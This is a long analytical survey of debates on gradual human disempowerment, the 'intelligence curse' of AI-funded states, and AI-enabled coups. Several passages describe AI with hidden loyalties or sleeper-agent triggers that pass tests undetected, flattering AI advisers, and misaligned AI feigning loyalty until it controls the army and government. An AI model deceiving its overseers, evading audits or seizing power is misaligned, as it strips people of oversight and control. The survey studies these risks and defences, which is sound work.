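The comparison with the king is less helpful than it seems, because people noticed when kings lost their power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. People who own very valuable machines would probably also resist if they could see what was happening. Kulveit's reply on culture is better. Davidson treats consumers' wishes as a check on what AI produces, but films, friends and advertisements help form those wishes, and AI may come to supply much of all three.

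Even if Davidson is right, most citizens could still lose their leverage. He expects only a small fraction of people to own capital that brings in significant income. He also accepts that states would lose much of their incentive to look after everyone else, and that power could become concentrated among owners, executives and officials. He mainly disagrees with the paper about whether those people would eventually lose their power too.

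The AI safety researchers Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt likewise think concentrated human power is more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. One reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a summary of the paper, agreed with them that the threat is not existential by itself, because humanity's potential would technically survive even if a billionaire took over the earth and killed nearly everyone who did not share his ideology. The billionaire's victims would still have lost all their leverage, though the reader's use of "existential" may be defensible.

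### Could people see it coming and stop it?

Roger asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. He also asked the authors for a simple story, plausible at every step, in which AI ends up in control instead of shareholders or dictators. Neither the paper nor the replies to him give such a story in any detail, which is a gap in the argument.

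Greenblatt thinks well-aligned AI would let people protect themselves without any grand agreement. Each owner would have an AI representative as capable as anyone else's. If a rival found a good way to gain influence, the owner's representative could copy it, so people would keep roughly the share of power they started with. This is known as the strategy-stealing assumption.

Christiano, who proposed it, allowed for some loss. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining future influence, while people control 99 percent and spend a tenth of their share that way. The AI then gets about 9 percent of future influence, or 1/(1 + 9.9), which is a one-time loss for people.

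A commenter who defended the paper replied by describing a hypothetical race between two groups. Both start with people in charge and ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible, but one requires that its people stay in charge. The commenter expected the group without this requirement to win and its people to then lose control.

The outcome depends on whether keeping people in charge slows growth every year or reduces resources only once. Suppose, for illustration, that two firms start out equal, and one grows by 12 percent a year while the other grows by 10 percent because it keeps people in charge. The slower firm's share of their combined resources falls from half to 29 percent after 50 years and to less than 3 percent after 200. If it instead gives up a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as the other firm, its share stays at 47 percent.

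Greenblatt expects safety work to delay a firm only once. In his version of the race, the firm that wants to keep control is anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position in that range equally likely. If alignment is already solved, it wins nearly half the time. Otherwise it spends a month on safety, which reduces its chance of finishing first to a third. He gives the safety work an even chance of succeeding, so the firm has a one in six chance of keeping control. He considers this a serious danger, but he would call it a failure to align AI and sees little in it that is gradual.

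Davidson adds that very few people would have to cooperate, because there are few leading companies and states. Their leaders will deal with each other repeatedly, which makes it easier to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. He finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China would let competition strip them of power while truthful AI advisers warned them.

Several problems make cooperation between states harder. Each side would want to inspect the other's AI before trusting it, but both might refuse for fear of giving away secrets. They would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. And a leader might knowingly let AI take over later in exchange for a century of wealth and power. Still, states have managed to limit some weapons despite similar problems.

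In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud argued that governments are unlikely to let the public have AI capable of organising an effective protest, and would keep the most capable models for themselves. Citizens would then be unable to coordinate with one another in the way the leaders Davidson describes could.

### Which of these dangers need misaligned AI?

Some of the reasons that people might fail to stop the process disappear if AI systems are well aligned, and others don't:

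| Why people might fail to stop it | Does this require misaligned AI? | Who loses influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI advisers hide or miss the trend | Yes, unless firms choose to sell flattering AI | Potentially everyone |
| Keeping AI under control costs more every year | Mostly | Careful groups first |
| States cannot verify each other's AI | No, distrust is enough | Citizens, and perhaps leaders |
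| Governments keep the best AI from the public | No | Citizens |
| Firms and states stop needing workers | No | People with little capital |

If AI is well aligned, the remaining dangers fall mostly on ordinary citizens. Kulveit and colleagues must assume either some misalignment or a great deal of bad judgement to show that owners and leaders would lose power too. Their argument about citizen leverage is therefore stronger than their claim about humanity as a whole.

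Kulveit disputes this way of dividing the question because it leaves open whom the AI is aligned with. A ministry's AI might faithfully serve the ministry while the minister approves whatever it proposes. He thinks the danger remains if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts tolerably well, and would go away only under a much more demanding definition, such as carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection. Davidson asks why a minister wouldn't notice and change the system's instructions. Today's ministers sometimes fail to control their departments, but they usually keep enough power to cause trouble.

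Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument. In his story, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers who like flattery. Truthful AI makes its users and its makers look bad, so companies stop selling it and come to believe their own advertising. People adopt ideologies that excuse what they are already doing, and they hear warnings as insults. By the end, AI systems are spending more than 99 percent of resources on things no human values.

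He found the story more convincing than he had expected, even in a version where engineers know how to align AI but companies choose not to. He still guesses that the disempowerment of all humans after alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks millions of AI researchers would probably solve alignment while humans were slowly losing influence. This is more plausible now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research, though someone still has to direct it at alignment.

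Citizens' legal rights can outlast the circumstances that produced them, but something still has to enforce them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that if people no longer have any leverage, their rights can be enforced only by another AI that cares about them or by a constraint inside the AI itself, which amounts to alignment. If the rulers are human, officials and soldiers who can still refuse orders might enforce those rights instead.

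### Resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse. The public in them hardly reacts, although new machines have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830. Jedlička expects today's threatened workers, many of them skilled professionals, to be better at organising. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly, and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

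Jedlička is right that people will react, but his historical examples do not show that they will win. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers, whom he also mentions, did better, winning limits on the use of AI when they struck in 2023. The studios still needed their scripts then, so resistance seems most likely to work early.

He also doubts that every country would adopt AI in the same way. The European Union's worker protections might soften job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI if it saw a threat. Such differences would give citizens in some countries more time and let others learn from them. They would last only if countries that moved slowly could withstand competitive pressure from those that moved fast.

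By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* suggested in its headline that this might be the hardest such scenario to stop, and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important, but is very uncertain how likely it is and does not know which remedies would work best.

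## The intelligence curse: rulers and firms stop investing in people

One danger Kulveit and colleagues describe is a government that lives on AI profits and, like an oil state, has little reason to represent its citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, two writers on AI, centred their April 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, on the same comparison with oil states. They argue that states and firms look after ordinary people largely because people make them money, and will stop once AI makes the money instead.

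The series grew out of two earlier essays. Laine published "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition" in December 2024, and Drago followed it with the essay that named the curse. Drago assumed that the curse would begin once widely available AI was better, cheaper and more reliable than people at most economic activity. He also assumed, without deriving it, that lock-in would follow one to five years later. If he is right, voters would have one or two elections in which to respond.

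### Automation from the bottom up

Drago and Laine start with a large office firm that hires many graduates every year, gives them its simplest tasks and promotes some of them. They imagine that in 2030 an AI system can do a junior employee's work 20 percent faster and 10 percent better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. Most firms would respond by hiring fewer graduates, which saves money without layoffs, rather than sacking everyone immediately.

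Later systems end entry-level hiring. A recession or a bad quarter then gives the firm an excuse to dismiss its remaining junior staff, and the next systems take over their managers' work. Eventually only the top executives are left, and the board may then decide that AI would do their jobs better too. Drago and Laine call this process pyramid replacement. They admit that the last step is their most speculative, and think judgement and local knowledge could keep human chief executives in place for years.

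This order makes resistance harder. People a firm never hires cannot strike or resign, and the executives who decide whether to automate are the last to lose their jobs. Existing staff may accept a hiring freeze, though it leaves fewer of them to fight later layoffs.

Regulation, unions and sceptical managers could all slow the process. Senior people in professions that depend on prestige or personal relationships may be hard to replace, and manual workers should keep their jobs for longer because robots lag behind office software. Evidence on whether young workers are already losing out is mixed. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher whom Drago and Laine quote, estimated about a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and about a two-in-three chance by 2125. By his estimate, Drago and Laine's default outcome will probably not happen in the next two decades.

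### When money can buy talent

Laine's essay argues that money will matter more after AGI, contrary to what many people expect. Today even very rich people struggle to buy first-rate work, because it is hard to judge a skill you don't have, few people are outstanding at anything, and many of those who are care more about their subject than their salary. AI that matched the best people would remove these obstacles. Anyone with enough money could run a thousand copies of an AI as good as a star researcher, and the copies would work on whatever the buyer wanted, within the limits of their training.

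Rulers and firms would then no longer have to fear that a few irreplaceable experts might quit. Outsiders would also find it harder to rise by outperforming the people already in charge. An investment fund, for example, could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without needing human founders. Drago and Laine expect politics to change less than most other routes to power, since most voters will probably want human politicians. Their best case is a society like Norway, but richer and much more unequal, where everybody lives well but a family's standing depends on what it owned when AI arrived.

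Drago and Laine doubt that governments would correct this by redistributing wealth. They rely on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions came only from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. That may be too pessimistic, because taxes and benefits already narrow the income gap every year in most rich countries. The argument also depends on how much better expensive AI is than cheap AI. If the difference is small, a poor but ambitious person can also have the equivalent of a staff of experts. Drago and Laine know of no general argument that settles whether paying for more intelligence will keep bringing a large advantage.

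### The oil-state argument

Drago and Laine think rulers have a financial reason to look after people, besides the fear of votes and revolts. Schools, courts and roads make people more productive, so they pay for themselves. If AI does the work, that reason disappears. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state no longer earns anything by paying for the school.

An example with invented figures shows how large the change could be. A country has an income of 1,000, with 700 in wages and 300 in profits, and its government taxes both at 30 percent. The government can spend 20 on schools and health care, which raises wages by a tenth, or 70, or on data centres, which raises profits by 40. AI later triples the country's income, but wages fall to 200. A tenth of wages is now 20, while spending 20 on data centres raises profits by 100.

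| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 700 | 200 |
| Profits | 300 | 2,800 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 70% | 7% |
| Extra tax from schools and health care | 21 | 6 |
| Extra tax from data centres | 12 | 30 |
| The 20 as a share of revenue | 7% | 2% |

Before the change, schools and health care return slightly more than they cost and are a better investment than data centres. Afterwards they lose 14, so a government that cared only about revenue would build data centres instead. But it could also afford the schools three times as easily, and if voters can still remove it from office, a loss of 14 out of 900 is a small price for staying in office.

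Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who do no paid work. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on how AI could make people powerless, points out that the baby boomers no longer have jobs but are the most powerful group in every Western country. They vote, and so do their working children, who would object if the state abandoned their parents. Under full automation, citizens would still have votes but none would work, and no country has ever been in that situation.

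Drago and Laine think the curse would be worse with AI than with oil. Rulers of oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, and they still need soldiers and officials. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too. They add that a state which taxes its AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind rivals that don't. They use ancient weapons to show how technology can change which societies survive. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield, but iron could arm whole infantries, which spread power more widely.

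An early reader of Drago's essay thought the comparison with oil failed for a different reason. Oil keeps its value while it sits in the ground, but a company that stops improving its AI soon loses out to competitors, so its owners could not simply live on the income. The reader thought that owners who had to spend everything on staying ahead would have even less to spare for anyone else. But this competition could also lower prices for customers and leave rulers with smaller profits to live on.

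### What oil has done to governments

The political scientist Michael Ross gave the resource curse its best-known statistical support in 2001. He compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found tentative support for three explanations: oil lets rulers keep taxes low and hand out benefits, it pays for police and soldiers, and it makes a country richer without the schooling and skilled jobs that usually help people organise.

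In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that relying on natural resources makes countries less democratic. Countries with oil differ from those without it in many ways that are hard to measure, such as their history before drilling began, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources, and some results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

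Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period hid a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took over their oil industries. After that, oil did seem to make a transition to democracy less likely. If they are right, oil's effect depends on who receives the income, which supports Drago and Laine's focus on revenue. But their evidence mostly concerns dictators who stay in power, and it is much weaker on whether oil destroys established democracies. Venezuela lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and his successor after four decades, but it had depended on oil the whole time, so oil alone cannot explain why democracy failed when it did.

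In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, two of the series' main examples, differ in too many other ways to prove anything. The reply cited scholars who trace the character of a state to where its money comes from. In nineteenth-century Peru, for instance, income from guano, sold as fertiliser, let the government borrow heavily without modernising its taxes. This income weakened the state, but it also helped the poorest citizens by letting the government abolish a tax that fell hardest on them.

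Drago and Laine suggest watching where a government's revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They say the curse is taking hold when a government's sources of revenue start to look like those of Norway, which gets about 30 percent from oil, Congo, which gets about a third from mining, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 percent from oil. But Norway and Congo get nearly the same share from natural resources and treat their citizens very differently. The share may show that a government has less need of its taxpayers, but it is little help in predicting how the government will treat them.

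### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. It has since saved over $1.7 trillion in a public fund, more than $300,000 per person.

Alaska shares its oil money more directly. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil royalties. After oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend had to go through the same budget process as other state spending. Walker's successor won office in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend. Politicians still had to compete for residents' votes, even though residents had no guaranteed right to the money.

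The Gulf monarchies spend generously on citizens who cannot vote them out. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine use, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion early in his reign and spent on public services to win his subjects' loyalty.

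The Gulf also shows that rulers can need people's labour without treating them well. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work there, and a foreign worker who strikes risks deportation. Citizens, whose labour matters less, receive most of the benefits. This fits the game that Clark and colleagues describe, in which workers have leverage only if they can credibly threaten to withdraw their labour.

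Drago and Laine do not think people can rely on Oman's solution. A ruler who has bought off a revolt can go back to repression later. AI could help him find plotters early or fight them with drones, which would remove the threat of revolt that led Oman to build hospitals.

### Would a strong democracy escape?

Drago and Laine think democracy might protect a country from the intelligence curse. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this decline. They consider democracy a likely precondition for escaping the intelligence curse, and expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to succumb to it. They also warn that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that by 2024 freedom around the world had declined for nineteen years in a row.

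But they don't think good institutions alone would be enough, because AI would keep weakening the incentives that support them. A reader of Drago's first essay argued more bluntly that democracy depends on the economic and military importance of ordinary people and would not survive without it.

Norway's example doesn't settle this disagreement, because about 70 percent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians as officials, nurses and soldiers. Alaska also needs its workers, and it is subject to US federal courts. These cases show that a strong democracy can handle a windfall while it still depends on its people. They are good evidence about the early years of the intelligence curse, when wages are falling but people still do much of the work, but much weaker evidence about the years after that.

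### Keeping people economically relevant

Drago and Laine propose three remedies, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. The first is to prevent AI catastrophes. They fear that an engineered pandemic or a rogue AI would frighten governments into putting all advanced AI under a single authority, which could then ignore everyone else. They want governments to fund defences on the scale of the American programme that produced Covid vaccines. The defences would include checking orders for synthetic DNA, testing sewage for new pathogens, rewriting insecure software and aligning AI systems. If powerful AI is less dangerous, governments have less reason to keep it from the public.

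The second remedy is to spread AI widely, starting with tools that help people work instead of replacing them. Small businesses could train AI on their own local knowledge and keep that data away from the large companies. Later, each person could have AI agents that follow their particular wishes and earn income for them. The state would tax this as personal income, which would restore some of its reason to care how people are doing. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Drago has since co-founded a company, Workshop Labs. He discussed its privacy-preserving approach in the Future of Life Institute interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

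The third proposal is to strengthen democracy before people lose their economic value. This would include campaign finance reform, tougher anti-corruption rules, and courts and legislatures fast enough to restrain an executive that uses AI. Governments would also prepare to share the proceeds of automation, perhaps through a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs.

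The reader who doubted that democracy could survive also found it hard to think of any technology that would keep people economically relevant. A tool that helps a worker may later do the whole job, and an agent that earns money for its owner could usually earn as much without her. Drago and Laine concede that human augmentation is not a permanent fix. In April 2025 they hoped it would last at least a few years, because AI was still poor at long tasks and at work whose quality is hard to measure. They argue that even a temporary fix would give more people time to acquire a share of the AI economy, and voters time to organise.

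That is a reasonable case for delay, but in the long run people would depend on owning AI and on the democratic state that protects their ownership. Drago and Laine therefore rely on law, which they had argued would not hold by itself once people were no longer needed.

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that the work AI leaves to people might not give them leverage. Many people might move into jobs where customers want a human, such as therapy, fitness coaching or live performance, but a strike by podcasters or personal chefs would not stop the economy. Today, office workers benefit because lorry drivers and dockers can bring a country to a halt. On this view, the second remedy should protect jobs that the state cannot do without, which is much harder than keeping people employed.

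### Can governments tax the new income?

The oil comparison assumes that the state will collect plenty of money from AI, which the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) questions in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Income tax would fall just as more people needed welfare, so the government would have to strike a deal with AI companies to get the money. In return, the companies would gain a say in what the government paid for. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can bargain with the government, because it can move its profits abroad or threaten to cut off a service that the whole economy uses.

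Carvalho also thinks rich families might stop using markets. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profits, and the state taxes several of these transactions. If the factory instead made robots that grew the family's food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. This would be less of a problem than he suggests, since the state could tax the land, the factory or the robots. But the state would need enough power over the owners to do so, and he expects the owners to have no material interest in anyone else's welfare.

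He presents all this as an unlikely worst case. Like Drago and Laine, he expects elites who no longer need workers to withdraw support for public schools, health care and a basic income. He recommends competition policy that limits how much of the economy any company controls, some legislators chosen by lottery, and national AI systems outside the United States. Cheap AI that anyone could run would weaken the companies' power over governments, but he thinks elites would still stop needing workers.

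Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, want researchers to study a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that companies count when they bill for the use of language models. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that charged a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The revenue would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, though it could take effect only once AI profits had become very large.

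Their description of oil states is careless. They say most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. They acknowledge that companies could underreport their tokens or run models on their own machines, and that outsiders do not yet have reliable ways to check the count. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

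The design has another weakness as a remedy for the intelligence curse. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumers and exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay nothing extra. The tax would give the state only a little reason to care whether people can afford AI services. If the government gave a citizen $100 and she spent all of it on taxed AI services, it would get back about $9.

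## AI-enabled coups: a small group no longer needs helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the AI strategy research group Forethought argue that a small group or even one person could use AI to seize a state. This could happen before the intelligence curse, which takes hold as wages fall, because the plotters would only need AI that could replace the soldiers, officials and experts whose help coups have always required, rather than AI that could do everyone's job.

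"AI-Enabled Coups" considers AI that is better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. According to the paper, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

### Why plotters have needed other people

Singh argued that coups are coordination games, so a minority of the army can win if everyone else thinks it has already won. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior officers to a meeting and announce that everyone there supports the coup. Some officers had agreed beforehand and others had been vague, but nobody objects, so each concludes that the rest support it.

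Leaders who control the army still need people's cooperation to run a country. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders became so unpopular that they eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. The country worked badly when people did not want to cooperate.

Leaders who already hold office need even more help. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes the checks on his power one by one. Venezuela lost its democracy this way. The leader has to justify each step to his supporters, which limits how brazen he can be. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but Davidson thinks these democracies are much less secure against executive coups.

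Helpers can also be a danger to the ruler. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that the generals who win wars are also the ones best placed to stage a coup. Dictators therefore tend to pick loyal mediocrities, and govern badly as a result. With AI, they could instead watch their subordinates more closely, using software that flags a change in a local official's spending, or replace them. Gunitsky is sceptical, and begins with Stanisław Lem's fable of a robot king who merges with his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but falls asleep and has dreams that conspire against him.

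### What would make a coup easier

Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A leader who replaces staff with AI could make every replacement loyal to him. Soldiers and officials have consciences and friends, and some will refuse an illegal order, but AI systems would obey whomever their designers had told them to obey. A president could openly insist that military AI follow the commander-in-chief, and Davidson is not confident that American law would forbid this, because the Constitution was not written with AI armies in mind. After a coup, the ruler could use loyal AI to do the work of people who went on strike, and eventually to replace the supporters who had put him in power.

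AI with a hidden loyalty would behave normally in tests and everyday work while serving one person's interests. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they detect that a certain year has arrived. The leader of an AI company would be in the best position to plant such a loyalty, especially once AI did most of the company's research and few human employees were left to notice. Each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next, until it reached the systems the company supplied to the army.

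The plotters might need only a small share of military AI systems. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10 percent were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designing military AI to stay out of politics is therefore risky, even though it might seem the safest choice.

Exclusive access means a few people have much stronger AI than anyone else. A company has its newest model before its customers do, and a government could demand sole use of a model on security grounds. Those in control would have the equivalent of millions of expert advisers on strategy, law, propaganda and weapons, none of whom would leak to the press. Davidson thinks the most obvious use of this advantage would be to work out how to get AI systems loyal to them into the government and the army.

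The report ends its summary with a story that combines all three. In 2030, the United States puts AI development under a single project and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he follows his AI adviser's suggestion to make all later systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect the secret loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The coup doesn't require any job losses outside the project and the armed forces.

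### Who could still refuse

In Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson describes three routes to power: taking over a country's existing military, building a private force, and dismantling the checks on an elected leader.

On the military route, plotters use AI systems that the armed forces have already adopted. Soldiers and officers can refuse to take part as long as the army needs them to fight. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, notes that armies ask their members to use independent judgement in a few narrow circumstances, such as when an order is illegal. As machines replace soldiers and officers, control could shift towards a single point at the top, where one hacker, plotter or misaligned system could take control of a decisive part of the force.

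Soldiers' refusal to obey would stop mattering once automated units could win a confrontation with them, or once everyone else believed the units would win. This would happen long before the last soldier left. A president could then order drones to clear a protest that human soldiers would have left alone. The officials and engineers who decide whom the machines obey have the most power to prevent this, but only until the machines are in service.

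A private group could instead build its own force, perhaps in automated factories that it presents as a military research project. Davidson thinks this route depends most on what superintelligence could do. American companies have sometimes arranged coups in much poorer countries, but he knows of no arms manufacturer that tried to overthrow its own government. Arms makers need soldiers to use their weapons and would have to persuade rival suppliers to join in, whereas a single company whose AI designed and operated most of the weapons would need neither soldiers nor rival suppliers.

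While the company still had staff, they could refuse to help or warn the public. Most other citizens would have to rely on their government to stop the company. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) thinks governments would often succeed, because they can see a company becoming too powerful and have the means to intervene. This is the main reason nonplus assigns most of the risk to routes involving a head of government.

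An elected leader who dismantles checks and balances has to get past the largest number of people. Judges, legislators, civil servants, journalists and voters can all resist, and in Venezuela opponents even jailed the future ruler for a while. AI could help a leader monitor his opponents, produce propaganda and find gaps in the constitution. It could also replace unwilling officials a few at a time. Voters would keep their leverage as long as enough officials and soldiers would refuse to help him ignore an election.

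This route may not require very advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares systems used under different kinds of government and finds that the same features aid repression in all of them, including pooled personal data, weak oversight and too much trust in automated decisions. Many of these systems did not need to be very accurate to aid repression. Davidson worries most about countries like China and Russia, whose rulers have already completed perhaps half of the steps.

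### Force first, jobs later

Drago and Laine expect people to lose their jobs first, and governments to lose interest in them afterwards. In an AI-enabled coup, citizens could instead lose their military and administrative leverage while nearly all of them were still working, so nobody could predict the loss from unemployment figures.

A new ruler would still need farmers, nurses and electricians, so the share of essential work that needs citizens (s in the first section's worked example) would remain high. A general strike might bring him down. But he could use surveillance to find the organisers and drones to break up their meetings, which would lower the chance that people act together (q). Workers might end up without leverage even though he needs them, like the forced labourers in Clark and colleagues' game.

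If the intelligence curse followed a coup that had ended democracy, AI would take over citizens' work and they would have no vote with which to claim a share of what it produced. Citizens would therefore have their best chance to undo the coup soon after it, while the ruler still needed their work. That period would be shorter if AI was already very capable at the time of the coup.

### The parallel with AI takeover

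Researchers who worry about misaligned AI describe a takeover in which AI systems pretend to be loyal until they run enough of the army, the government and the AI companies to seize control. Davidson and his co-authors describe almost the same process, except that the AI serves a person. Both dangers grow when AI replaces people who might object, when one project is far ahead, and when outsiders cannot properly test its systems. Davidson ranks coups second in importance to AI takeover, but thinks further work on coups would do more good because few people study them.

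Filan argued that if alignment means that AI does what its operator wants, solving it would prevent AI takeover but give a would-be dictator a dependable army. Davidson thinks this matters less than it seems to, because a president who wrongly believed his robots were loyal would stage the coup anyway, and the robots would later replace him. In his view, solving alignment would increase the danger of a coup mainly if leaders would otherwise have held back because they knew it was unsolved.

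Filan hoped that this fear would also deter companies. A company that planted a hidden loyalty would have proof that AI can hide its aims, and should wonder whether its AI was hiding something from the company too. Davidson replied that an AI could pass a test much more easily if a large team had trained it to do so than if it had to work out how to cheat by itself. The company could also hold back some tests and not train the AI to pass them. But he conceded that plotters would have to push their AI into the army faster than their rivals did, and that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to do this.

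One reader of the report argued that if a dictator would be less bad than misaligned AI, and a coup would end the race that makes AI takeover likely, then perhaps people should not try so hard to prevent coups. The reply was that a coup would be an excellent opportunity for misaligned AI, because a plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him and can find few people to check it when most people oppose him. Even if the AI gave power back to the plotter, the race with other countries might continue. Ordinary citizens would lose their leverage whether the AI or the plotter ended up in power.

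### Rules, audits and shared access

Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers and governments to agree on rules for legitimate use before AI can help with a coup. AI systems would follow the law instead of any one person's wishes, and military systems would answer to several people.

Filan objected that a country can obey its laws too strictly. The United States exists because colonists broke British law, and an automated army might have stopped them. Davidson agreed that this was a difficulty, since anyone who automates an army has to decide in advance, at least implicitly, whom it would support if California declared independence and most of the country approved. He suggested that AI could follow its best prediction of how Supreme Court judges acting in good faith would rule.

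Audits would assume that someone had deliberately hidden loyalties in a model and would look for them. Few researchers have studied this kind of audit so far. Davidson also proposes that companies deposit copies of their models in a secure place. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints to check that each copy matched the model in use. Plotters could not destroy these copies, so they would have to fear that better tests would expose them years later. He also encourages employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out.

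"AI-Enabled Coups" also recommends that several institutions have access to the strongest AI. Davidson thinks even two independent companies would help a lot, because each could audit the other's models. One company's AI could operate a military robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. He prefers several regulated projects to one central project, though he thinks a carefully designed central project could still be safer than leaving company leaders as unconstrained as they are now.

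Torges borrows three safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons. Armies can verify that orders are genuine, limit how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and require a second party to approve the use of force or let subordinates refuse illegal orders. Commanders have good reason to accept the first two, which protect their control against hackers and misaligned AI. They often resist the third because it constrains them, yet it usually requires their agreement.

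The people best placed to stage a coup also have the most say over the precautions, which is a serious weakness in the programme. Davidson and his co-authors answer that no leader can be sure of being the one who wins, so even powerful people should want limits on everyone. That is a good argument while several groups have a chance, but it will not persuade someone who is already clearly ahead. A president could also use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put his own allies in charge of AI companies.

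### How hard is it to seize hard power?

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suppose. As a company commander in the US Army, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and power grid. The American military has more than two million troops and around 750 bases abroad. Its equipment generally sits offline behind physical security, and people operate it. Even the drones need crews to switch them on or launch them.

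AI would therefore have to capture this arsenal, build its own or persuade the armed forces not to fight. Steckler grants that it might overcome any single obstacle, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them. For example, a plot that needed five separate steps, each with an even chance of success, would succeed about 3 percent of the time.

His target is rogue AI, and his argument applies only in part to human plotters:

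| Obstacle | Rogue AI | Head of state | Company leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding existing weapons | Has to break in or win trust | Already has legal command | Has to plant hidden loyalties |
| People who operate them | Has to persuade or replace them | Can give them orders, which they may refuse | Has to persuade or replace them |
| Building a new force | Has to find factories and avoid notice | Can ask for a budget | Has to get past the government |
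| Secrecy | Essential | Often unnecessary | Essential, possibly for years |

Multiplying separate probabilities for each step of a coup would understate a head of state's chances, because the steps are linked. A president who wins the argument over whom military AI should obey makes most of the later steps easier. He also would not have to defeat two million troops if most of them stayed in their barracks.

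Company leaders face difficulties closer to those Steckler describes. Davidson himself expects a future army to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, which contractors and security officers would already be checking for Chinese interference. He thinks keeping all the systems secretly loyal to one group might be impossible.

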